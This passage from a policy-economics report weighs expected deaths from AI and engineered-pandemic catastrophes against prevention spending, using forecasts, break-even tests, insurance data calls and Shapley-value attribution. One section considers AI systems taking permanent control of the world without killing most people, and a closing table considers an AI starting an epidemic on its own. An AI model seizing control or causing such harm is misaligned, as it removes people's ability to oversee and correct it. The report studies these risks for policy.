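The tournament's definition of a catastrophe leaves out AI disasters with fewer than about 800 million deaths. Righetti's estimate covers part of this range, namely epidemics started by individuals or small groups. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 0.38% risk of extinction for 8 billion people amounts to about 390,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year is about 3% of that, and a rougher estimate of 50,000, which replaces his medians with means, is about 13%. Both epidemic estimates assume that AI passes his two capability thresholds and nobody responds, so smaller AI-enabled epidemics seem unlikely to change the comparison for the whole century.

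Sub-extinction events matter much more in the near term, because the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at only 0.0001%. That amounts to about 1,000 expected deaths a year from 2022 to 2030, a twelfth of Righetti's figure. The annual average rises to 120,000 between 2030 and 2050 and 560,000 after that. The experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.02%, which already implies 200,000 expected deaths a year. An official who budgets only for the next few years should therefore worry more about epidemics than about extinction if they accept the superforecasters' figures, but not if they accept the experts'.

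For engineered pathogens, forecasters also estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. According to Williams, the medians by 2100 were 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts. Subtracting the figures for pandemics that kill more than 10% leaves 3.2% and 7.25% for the range between 1% and 10%. If pandemic sizes in this range are spread evenly on a log scale, the average one kills 3.9% of humanity. Including this range raises the biorisk experts' expected sub-extinction deaths from 0.78 to 1.07 per expected extinction death, so sub-extinction events cause slightly more expected deaths than extinction. The difference means little, especially since the estimates come from surveys with different numbers of participants, but it shows that the lower limit a study chooses can change which is larger.

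### When the deaths happen

A catastrophe in 2090 would kill few people who are alive in 2026, because most of them will have died by then. Counting only people alive today therefore gives early events more weight. In the tournament, both groups placed a larger share of the risk in the second half of the century for extinction than for other catastrophes, so counting this way gives sub-extinction events more weight relative to extinction.

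Suppose that 90% of today's population would still be alive when an average catastrophe struck before 2050, and 50% when one struck between 2050 and 2100. Suppose also that these people would otherwise have lived another 35 years in the earlier case and 17 in the later one. The break-even shares for AI by 2100 then change as follows.

| What counts | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, without regard to timing | 22% | 33% |
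| Deaths among people alive today | 17% | 32% |
| Life-years lost by people alive today | 13% | 31% |

Accounting for when the events would happen widens the lead of sub-extinction events over extinction in the superforecasters' expected deaths. It barely changes the experts' result, because the experts expected more than a third of the extinction risk to come before 2050. Discounting would have a similar effect.

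Lewis also points out that the same $1 billion spent ten years later would do less for people alive now, since some of them would have died and people born in the meantime would not count. If extinction risk is low now and rises later, as he thinks plausible, his estimate is too favourable. The forecasts for 2030 suggest that the correction could be large.

### Other forecasts, up to 2026

Older forecasts make sub-extinction events less likely to match extinction in expected deaths. Hadshar compares the tournament with the 2008 conference survey, in which the median chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. Taken literally, these figures imply no chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people but leaves survivors. Metaculus forecasts put an AI catastrophe at 3.99% and extinction at 1.9%, so a catastrophe short of extinction would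 have to kill 91% of people on average to match the expected deaths from extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In a check question, the two groups' median probabilities that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years were 32% and 1%. If existential catastrophe is treated as extinction, the worried group's estimates imply more expected deaths from extinction than from these very large sub-extinction events, even if each of those events kills almost everyone. The sceptics' estimates imply at least four times as many expected deaths from the sub-extinction events as from extinction. Which kind of event matters more therefore seems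 to depend partly on how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

Forecasts from 2026 reflect far more capable AI, but few cover both extinction and smaller catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

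| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The published summary gives no probability for extinction. In the rapid scenario, sub-extinction events cause more expected deaths than extinction if the experts would put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 2.0%, assuming such events kill 26% of people on average, or below 2.8%, assuming they kill 39%. In 2022, the tournament's experts gave extinction a quarter of the probability they gave AI catastrophe. A quarter of the 10% chance of catastrophe in the rapid scenario is 2.5%, which is between the two limits, so the newer forecasts also leave it unclear which causes more expected deaths.

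In the rapid scenario, half of the catastrophe risk up to 2100 comes before 2050, when most people alive today will still be living. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, more of the expected deaths will come from events below that threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

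Two other recent sources don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate expected deaths from AI catastrophes short of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean Metaculus forecast, as of March 2026, of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, not just AI. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so expected deaths can't be calculated from these probabilities.

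### A takeover that leaves people alive

AI systems might take permanent control of the world without killing most people. Some forecasts give a single probability for that outcome and extinction together. In a 2023 survey, researchers asked AI specialists for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

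Even researchers who expect a loss of control may be unsure how many people would die. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more reliable alignment. He added that "most people could die" in that case, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). "Most people" means more than half of humanity but not all of it, and "could" allows for far fewer deaths.

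The VSL method assigns no cost to a takeover that kills nobody. People might pay a great deal to keep control of their future, but measuring this would require a separate estimate of willingness to pay, which wage data on dangerous jobs cannot provide. The omission can be large. Treating the specialists' 5% as the probability of extinction gives 415 million expected deaths, but the figure falls to about 208 million if half of that 5% refers to a takeover without deaths.

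## Testing prevention spending when the probability is disputed

Forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 or more, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. It can assume that a programme lowers the risk by some amount and check whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Or it can do a break-even analysis, starting from the cost and working out how far the programme would have to lower the risk to justify it.

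Shulman and Thornley assume how much prevention spending would reduce the risk. On their figures, $400 billion of American spending pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year chance of a catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points. To break even against an event that kills 1% of Americans, the same programme would have to lower the chance by 3.4 points, which is more than forecasters' estimates of the whole risk of an engineered pandemic that size. The programme's $10 billion for AI would have to lower the chance of such an event by only 0.085 points.

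### A $400 billion programme, line by line

The programme covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The listed costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for biosecurity, and Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion as an upper limit. They then calculate the benefit to Americans as follows.

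| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the ten-year chance of a catastrophe | assumed | 0.1 points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5 billion / 9 billion | 0.055 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at a VSL of $7 million | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

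The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. A cut of 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800 per person over ten years, which is small enough for the ordinary VSL to apply. Most of the other inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. The VSL is at the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the discount rate is the highest official one, and all the costs fall at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. If the government spread the $400 billion evenly over the ten years, the present value of the cost would fall to about $280 billion and the ratio would rise to 2.3.

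The result changes as follows under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Only Americans alive in 2025 count | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| $100,000 per healthy year of life instead of a VSL | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| Cut of 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Cut of 0.5 points, VSL of $11.8 million, discount rate of 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

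Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the programme's effect than 0.1. The figure for Americans alive in 2025 comes from population projections, which imply that this group would receive about 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. The programme therefore narrowly passes a cost-benefit test that excludes later generations. The value of $100,000 per healthy year updates a $50,000 threshold that American researchers often apply to medical treatments. At $50,000 the programme as a whole would fail, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

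These figures exclude deaths abroad. Worldwide, the 0.1-point cut would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths, at a cost of $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for one country alone. On their cautious assumptions, the United States should not pay $1 trillion by itself for a 0.1-point cut, but a group of countries could reasonably do so.

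### Whether the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points

The result depends on the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley acknowledge they cannot fully defend in one chapter. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, differing in everything we are uncertain about. In their judgement, the programme would prevent a global catastrophe within ten years in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. The thought experiment restates the 0.1 points as a frequency but gives no evidence for it, so anyone who doubts the first figure will doubt the second for the same reasons.

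Their estimate of the total risk is a better check. They combine Toby Ord's figures for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The programme's 0.1-point cut would mean preventing about one in 18 of these catastrophes, which seems achievable. A cut of 0.5 points would mean preventing more than a quarter of them, which is a much bolder claim.

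The 1.85% estimate may be too high. Ord's 10% for AI covers any existential catastrophe, including a takeover that leaves people alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If only half of it is, the total falls to about 1.3% per decade. Shulman and Thornley also note that the dangers from AI and pathogens may peak after 2035. However, Ord's 3% for pandemics leaves out recoverable ones, which could make the estimate too low.

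On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even with a cut of 0.062 points. How plausible that is depends on the risk without the programme:

| Ten-year risk without the programme | Share the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.85% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| Below 0.062% | impossible |

People who put the risk at 1% or 2% can therefore disagree about the exact figure and still support the programme. Those who put it near 0.1% need strong evidence that the measures work. Some forecasts for AI are that low, such as the 2026 expert panel's 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow. If that figure is right, even eliminating the AI risk would not achieve the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and the rest would have to come from reducing risk in later years or from pandemics and nuclear war.

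### What a threshold of 5 billion deaths leaves out

The calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that kills 4 billion people, which could be as large as the benefit it counts. If the programme also lowered the ten-year chance of an event that kills a tenth of Americans by 0.5 percentage points, it would prevent another 165,000 expected deaths, nearly as many as the original 181,500.

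Catastrophes below the threshold may be considerably more likely than those above it. Shulman and Thornley cite Metaculus forecasts of a 33% chance that the world population falls by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that, if this happens, an engineered pathogen is the cause. Together these imply a 7.6% chance of such a pandemic, compared with Ord's estimate of 3% for an existential one.

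In a footnote, they argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented events like Covid-19. They use the $16 trillion estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States and assume a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that bad. Lowering that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they would break even if they prevented about 19% of such pandemics.

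This is the best-supported part of their case because it relies on a kind of event that has happened. But the share of pandemics that the measures would have to prevent depends on the cost of a pandemic, rising to 30% at the low end of the Institute for Progress's range ($10 trillion) and falling to 14% at the high end ($22 trillion). Counting only the 1.2 million confirmed American deaths, at $10 million each, gives 25%. The frequency is also uncertain. If the annual chance were 0.5% instead of 1%, the measures would have to prevent 37% of such pandemics at a cost of $16 trillion each.

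Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of a fifth is easily achievable, but they offer no trial or record of past programmes to support this. The argument also justifies vaccines and protective equipment as a defence against natural outbreaks, without considering AI, and any protection against AI-enabled outbreaks comes at no extra cost. No comparable history exists to justify research on AI safety.

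### How US agencies test rules against terrorism

Security agencies have faced the same problem since the attacks of September 2001. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, observed that security rules had largely escaped the analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules. One justification was that nobody understood the probabilities well. When RAND, an American research institute, examined a rule on travel documents at land borders, it judged the available data and methods inadequate for estimating the benefits of such rules and proposed combining break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk.

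The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, adopted body scanners without first asking for public comment, and a federal appeals court ordered it to do so. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) then used break-even analysis to show how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to justify their cost. According to GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, TSA put the total cost for 2008–2017 at $2.15 billion before discounting. At $10 million per death, the scanners would have to prevent about 215 deaths over the ten years, roughly the number of people on one full airliner. Counting the loss of the aircraft and the disruption to travel would lower that number.

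Break-even analysis replaces an unanswerable question about the probability of terrorism with one that officials can at least discuss, which is whether the scanners would stop one such attack in ten years. But it doesn't answer that question. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, complained that TSA had not estimated how much the scanners lower the chance of a successful attack, and thought the analysis read like a defence of a decision TSA had already made. Its reviewers gave another TSA proposal, which used four attack scenarios, four points out of five for the treatment of uncertainty but none for evidence that earlier rules had worked. An agency can score well on uncertainty by using break-even analysis even if it has no evidence that its earlier rules worked.

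### The cut that each event requires

For a programme that prevents deaths t years from now, the break-even cut in probability is

required cut = cost × (1 + r)^t / (VSL × number of deaths)

where r is the discount rate. The table applies this to the $400 billion programme and to its $10 billion for AI, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions: a VSL of $7 million, a 7% discount rate, ten years and 330 million Americans.

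| Share of Americans killed | Deaths | Required cut, $400 billion programme | Required cut, $10 billion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 330,000 | 34 points | 0.85 points |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 3.4 points | 0.085 points |
| 10% | 33 million | 0.34 points | 0.0085 points |
| 100% | 330 million | 0.034 points | 0.00085 points |

In the 1% row, preventing the event with certainty would save 3.3 million lives, worth $23.1 trillion when it occurs and $11.7 trillion today. Dividing $400 billion by $11.7 trillion gives 3.4%.

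A programme cannot cut a risk by 3.4 percentage points if the risk is smaller than that. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's median forecasts for an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity come to about 0.5% per decade for superforecasters and 1.3% for biorisk experts. Even if the whole programme eliminated such pandemics, that benefit alone would not cover its cost.

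The $10 billion for AI would have to remove about a sixth of the risk estimated by superforecasters, or a fifteenth of the risk estimated by experts. AI would not contribute to every engineered pandemic, so the spending would have to remove a larger share of the risk from those to which AI does contribute. That target is demanding for research spending but not absurd.

Less cautious assumptions reduce the required cuts. With a VSL of $10 million and a 3% discount rate, those in the 1% row fall by about half, to 1.6 points and 0.041 points. Doubling the VSL for deaths from deliberate attacks, as Robinson and colleagues suggested for terrorism, would halve them again. Counting survivors' losses would reduce them further, since in an event this size those losses could exceed the value of the deaths at $7 million each.

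The table also shows how easily an agency could manipulate a break-even test. A programme that needs an impossible 34-point cut in the probability of an event with 330,000 deaths needs a cut of only 0.034 points if the agency assumes that everybody dies. An honest analyst would therefore report several sizes of event and add up the benefits from all of them. Suppose that the $400 billion programme lowered the chance of an event that kills 1% of the population by 1 point, of one that kills 10% by 0.15 points, and of one that kills 5 billion people by 0.02 points. The benefits would cover 29%, 44% and 32% of the cost, or 105% in total, so the programme would pass even though it would fail on any one size of event alone.

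### Evidence that a programme works

Nobody could confirm a cut of 0.085 points by counting catastrophes. If a programme lowered the ten-year chance of an event from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent one event every 10,000 years on average. A decade without a catastrophe would be likely with or without the programme, and a catastrophe would not prove that the programme had failed.

The evidence has to come from the steps between the spending and the deaths. For safeguards against misuse of AI, a simple version is

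cut in probability = risk without safeguards × share of attacks that rely on AI × share of those that safeguards block × share of blocked attackers who find no other way

Suppose that the ten-year risk of a 1% event is 1%, half of the attacks rely on AI, safeguards block 40% of those, and half of the blocked attackers give up. The safeguards then reduce the risk by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points, which is just enough to justify spending $10 billion. If three-quarters of the blocked attackers switch to an unprotected model, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to justify the spending.

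Testers can measure how often safeguards block dangerous requests, but not what attackers would do when a model refuses to help. An agency that wanted to spend $10 billion could fund the measures in stages and set targets in advance for the parts it can test. It would still need expert judgement for the rest, even though the experts forecast the laboratory trial poorly.

Regulators can set numerical risk limits when risk estimates are more dependable, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues thought such limits were in principle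 the best basis for AI safety decisions, but judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable for companies to apply the limits directly. They recommended that companies rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, and use numerical risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra precautions.

They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Under break-even analysis, an agency that wants funding has the opposite incentive, because a higher estimate makes the required reduction in risk look easier to achieve. In both cases, someone other than the applicant should make the estimate.

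### What insurers estimate for the US Treasury

Insurers usually set prices using records of past losses, which are of little use for unprecedented attacks. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 therefore requires certain insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism, and in return the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In an annual "data call", the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay.

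Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the Treasury collects insurers' estimates of losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and propose doing the same for AI. For each scenario, insurers estimate their own losses and the government's share, and an outside organisation combines the answers. The Treasury began these data calls in 2016 and made them compulsory in 2017 for all but small insurers. At least 90% of the relevant companies respond, and more than 700 took part in 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion.

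The insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. If a similar exercise for AI cost $7 million a year, it would break even by preventing one expected death a year at a VSL of $7 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of what insurers already know would apply to AI, because a cyberattack or a toxic release causes similar damage whether or not AI is involved. They concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, whereas the Treasury's scenarios are local and limited.

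The exercise would help with only part of a cost-benefit analysis. It estimates what an event would cost if it happened, but the main dispute about AI is over how likely the event is. It also measures insured losses, which differ from deaths priced with the VSL. In an earlier scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The Treasury told insurers to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation, and allowed them to assume that the compensation would cover only medical expenses. An insurer that did so would count nothing for the loss of a worker's life, and its workers' compensation estimate would leave out people who were not at work.

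Insured losses could therefore rank catastrophes in the wrong order. The $240 billion from the nuclear scenario equals the value of 24,000 deaths at $10 million each. A pathogen that killed 330,000 Americans would cause a loss of $3.3 trillion on the same basis, yet might damage no property. An analyst could remove any death benefits from the insurers' estimates, to avoid double counting, and then add the value of the deaths. The insurers' figures would be more useful for grid failures and cyberattacks, which may destroy a lot of property and kill relatively few people, than for pandemics.

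### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, had already set out a theory for extending the data call to AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One group of people writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the last category into the second. A separate group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the results and starts again with a new scenario. The estimate for the known risks is then

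expected loss per year = sum over all scenarios of (frequency per year × average loss)

Suppose that underwriters expect an AI-enabled pandemic that kills 3.3 million Americans to occur once every 1,000 years. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $33 billion a year. In the paper's model, an analyst who relies only on history still has probability π of noticing an imagined risk, so on average the analyst misses a share 1 − π of the expected loss. If π is a quarter, that analyst leaves out about $25 billion a year.

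The model cannot show that the $33 billion is right, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the underwriters' estimates cannot be checked without a real catastrophe, and they add a term for the underwriters' mistakes. They assume that these mistakes average out to zero, which would make the estimate less precise but not biased. But if most underwriters overestimate the frequency tenfold, the estimated loss is also about ten times too high, and repeating the exercise will not correct it. Insurers have expertise in the cost of damage, but there is less reason to think that they can judge the frequency of unprecedented AI disasters better than other forecasters.

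Frightening stories could inflate the estimates, so the paper proposes keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability. In the model, this works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, which the paper assumes but does not show. Adding up scenarios could also exaggerate the risk, because the sum is valid only if the events do not overlap, and two stories about an engineered virus may describe largely the same danger.

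Writing scenarios is also useful without accurate probabilities, because a detailed story shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The authorities could interrupt the plot if suspicious requests to the AI system prompted checks on laboratories. For a cost-benefit analysis, underwriters could estimate the scenario's losses with and without those checks. The difference would be an estimate of the checks' benefit.

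### Rules on AI itself

Some of the main laws on catastrophic AI risk do not require anyone to price deaths. The federal order on cost-benefit analysis applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. According to Koessler and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act calls for safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act identifies those models by the computing used to train them (more than 10^25 operations), which is easy to measure but a poor guide to expected deaths.

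TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) proposed cybersecurity requirements for certain pipeline and rail companies, and the accompanying analysis includes a break-even test. The proposed rule is not about AI, but it addresses a threat close to the infrastructure failures discussed earlier. TSA cited the ransomware attack of May 2021, which shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines for a week and caused shortages and queues at petrol stations. That attack gives regulators some experience of disruption but little information about mass deaths.

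Andrew Leigh, a government minister, defended applying cost-benefit analysis to extinction in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He acknowledged that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to calculate, but argued that without the method governments would have no disciplined way to judge the scale of the loss. He also cited Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI risk, which have the accounting problem described earlier. The lecture does not assess any particular rule.

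An agency could begin by calculating how many deaths a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a rule requiring AI developers to test and protect their models cost $1 billion a year. At $10 million per death, it would have to prevent 100 expected American deaths a year. That is a fifth of the additional American deaths in Righetti's scenario of AI-enabled epidemics, or a twentieth on the rougher estimate that uses means instead of medians. If AI increased beginners' laboratory success only as much as the central estimate from the 2025 trial suggests, about 70 more Americans would die each year, and the rule's benefits would be less than its cost even if it prevented all of those deaths.

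## Crediting prevented deaths to AI, biosecurity or cyber budgets

An AI-assisted epidemic needs both an attacker who gets useful help from an AI system and biosecurity too weak to stop the attack. Either taking away the help or closing the gap in biosecurity prevents the epidemic, so an AI regulator and a health department can both cite the same prevented deaths when they ask for money.

Attribution means deciding which programme or budget gets the credit when several helped to prevent a death. It changes how many lives each programme appears to save, though not how many they save together, and can therefore determine whether a programme passes a cost-benefit test.

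### Two programmes that save the same people

In Righetti's scenario, lone attackers cause 14,000 deaths a year, 12,000 of them due to AI and 2,000 that would occur without it. (These are medians, but the example treats them as expected deaths.) Suppose an AI safeguard removes all of the uplift, and a biosecurity measure, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA, halves the risk of every epidemic, whether or not AI played a part.

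| Measures in place | Deaths per year | Deaths prevented | Value at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14,000 | none | none |
| AI safeguard only | 2,000 | 12,000 | $120 billion |
| Biosecurity measure only | 7,000 | 7,000 | $70 billion |
| Both | 1,000 | 13,000 | $130 billion |

If each programme reports the deaths it would prevent alone, the two reports add up to 19,000, more than the 14,000 deaths there were to prevent. The correct total is 13,000, because both reports count the same 6,000 AI-assisted deaths that either programme would have prevented.

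Blame overlaps in the same way. AI is responsible for 12,000 of the deaths, in the sense that they would not happen without it. If perfect biosecurity could stop every epidemic, weak biosecurity is responsible for all 14,000. Both statements are true, but adding the two figures gives 26,000 deaths because it counts 12,000 of them twice.

The size of the overlap depends on how well the programmes work. With B for the deaths that would occur without AI, U for the extra deaths due to AI, a for the share of those extra deaths that the safeguard prevents, and b for the share of all deaths that the biosecurity measure prevents,

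deaths prevented by both = aU + b(B + U) − abU

The last term is the number of deaths that would otherwise count twice. In the example it is 1 × 0.5 × 12,000 = 6,000, or 46% of the correct total. If the safeguard prevented only 20% of the extra deaths and the biosecurity measure only 10% of all deaths, each acting alone would save 2,400 and 1,400 people respectively, and 240 of these would count twice. That error is 7% of the correct total, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about U. Double counting is therefore mainly a problem for programmes expected to remove a large part of the risk.

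The formula applies when each measure works equally well with or without the other, but some measures depend on each other. For example, an AI company might report customers who ask suspicious questions, and DNA suppliers might then refuse those customers' orders. Neither step achieves much alone, so adding up their separate effects would underestimate their combined effect.

### How the credit depends on the order

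One way to avoid double counting is to credit the first programme with all the deaths it would prevent alone and the second with only the additional deaths it prevents. The total is then correct, but each programme's share depends on which is counted first.

| Rule | AI safeguard | Biosecurity measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safeguard first | 12,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Biosecurity measure first | 6,000 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
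| Shapley value | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| In proportion to what each prevents alone | 8,200 | 4,800 | 13,000 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each programme with the average number of deaths it prevents across all possible orders of adding the programmes. The AI safeguard is credited with 9,000 deaths prevented (the average of 12,000 and 6,000) and the biosecurity measure with 4,000 (the average of 7,000 and 1,000). With only two programmes, this splits the double-counted deaths equally, so each is credited with 3,000 fewer than it would be alone. Using the earlier estimates of the means (8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it) makes the numbers about four times larger, but the AI safeguard still gets 69% of the credit.

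The result also depends on how many programmes there are. Suppose that an AI safeguard and a health department's biosecurity programme could each prevent the same 900 deaths. Each gets credit for 450. If the department then splits the biosecurity programme into DNA screening and vaccines, and either could prevent all 900 deaths alone, each of the three programmes gets credit for 300. The split raises biosecurity's total credit from 450 to 600 without preventing any more deaths, so an agency could gain credit just by reorganising.

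Shapley credits also require a lot of data. Ten programmes can be in place in 1,024 different combinations, and an exact calculation needs an estimate of deaths for each. Even for two programmes, a survey may not provide enough numbers. In the expert survey described earlier, model safeguards and DNA screening together cut the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, but that total can be divided differently depending on what each would achieve alone. If the safeguards alone would cut the risk by 0.6 points and screening alone by 0.5, the Shapley credits are 0.475 and 0.375. If the separate cuts are 0.8 and 0.2, the credits are 0.725 and 0.125.

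According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 59% of the experts surveyed worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity and 17% only in laboratory biology. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but the respondents were chosen for their knowledge of biology. So their views on DNA screening probably deserve more weight than their views on how well companies can stop people from tricking a model.

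### Which number should decide spending

Decisions about new spending should count only what a programme adds to the measures already in place or firmly planned. Suppose that the AI safeguard costs $20 billion a year and the biosecurity measure $30 billion. Each passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone, with benefits of $120 billion and $70 billion. The biosecurity measure also passes on its Shapley value of 4,000 deaths, or $40 billion. But if the safeguard is already in place, the biosecurity measure prevents only 1,000 more deaths, so the government would spend $30 billion for a benefit of $10 billion.

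| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safeguard only | $120 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Biosecurity measure only | $70 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Both | $130 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion |

The government should fund only the safeguard. The Shapley value gives the wrong answer because it credits the biosecurity measure with people whom the safeguard would save anyway. If neither programme exists yet, the government can compare the combinations directly, as in this table, without choosing an order. Martin and Pindyck advise against judging large projects one at a time for the same reason.

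This answer assumes that the safeguard is certain to work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it fails completely, for example because attackers switch to an unprotected model. The biosecurity measure then prevents 7,000 deaths if the safeguard fails and 1,000 if it doesn't, or 2,200 on average. That is worth $22 billion, more than twice as much as before but still less than the measure's $30 billion cost. If the chance of failure is above one in three, the measure is worth its cost as insurance. A government that already has one programme therefore needs to know how likely that programme is to fail before deciding on a second.

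An averaging rule is more useful for sharing costs or reporting past results. If two charities each spent $100 million and achieved the results in the example, the first would report a cost of $8,300 per death prevented and the second $14,300. Together, however, they would have spent $200 million to prevent 13,000 deaths, or $15,400 per death, so both reports would make the charities look cheaper than their combined average. With Shapley values, the costs become $11,100 and $25,000 per death, which are consistent with the total. These figures describe what the charities have already done, and a donor still needs to know what the next gift would add.

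### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Analysts often sort catastrophes into categories before anyone designs a programme to prevent them, and one event can fit two categories. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran describe a February 2025 exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI to help engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. This is both an AI catastrophe and a biological one, so a study that counts the deaths under both headings and adds the totals will report 120 million deaths.

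Forecasting questions use different rules to attribute catastrophes to AI or to bioengineering. Metaculus's question about AI catastrophes covers only those "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", as quoted in *Probability of AI caused disaster*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether a genetically engineered pathogen would be the cause of death, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament's answers as the gold standard for biological risk. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* depends on evidence that somebody engineered the organism. Mantic's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a copy of a small market with few participants, excludes deaths in which AI was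 only a tool. The table shows how these rules would probably treat two kinds of epidemic.

| Question | People cause it with AI help | An AI starts it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, on AI catastrophes | probably excluded | included |
| Tournament, on engineered pathogens | included | included |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, on bioengineering | included | unclear |
| Mantic, on rogue AI | excluded | included if its operators could not have foreseen it |

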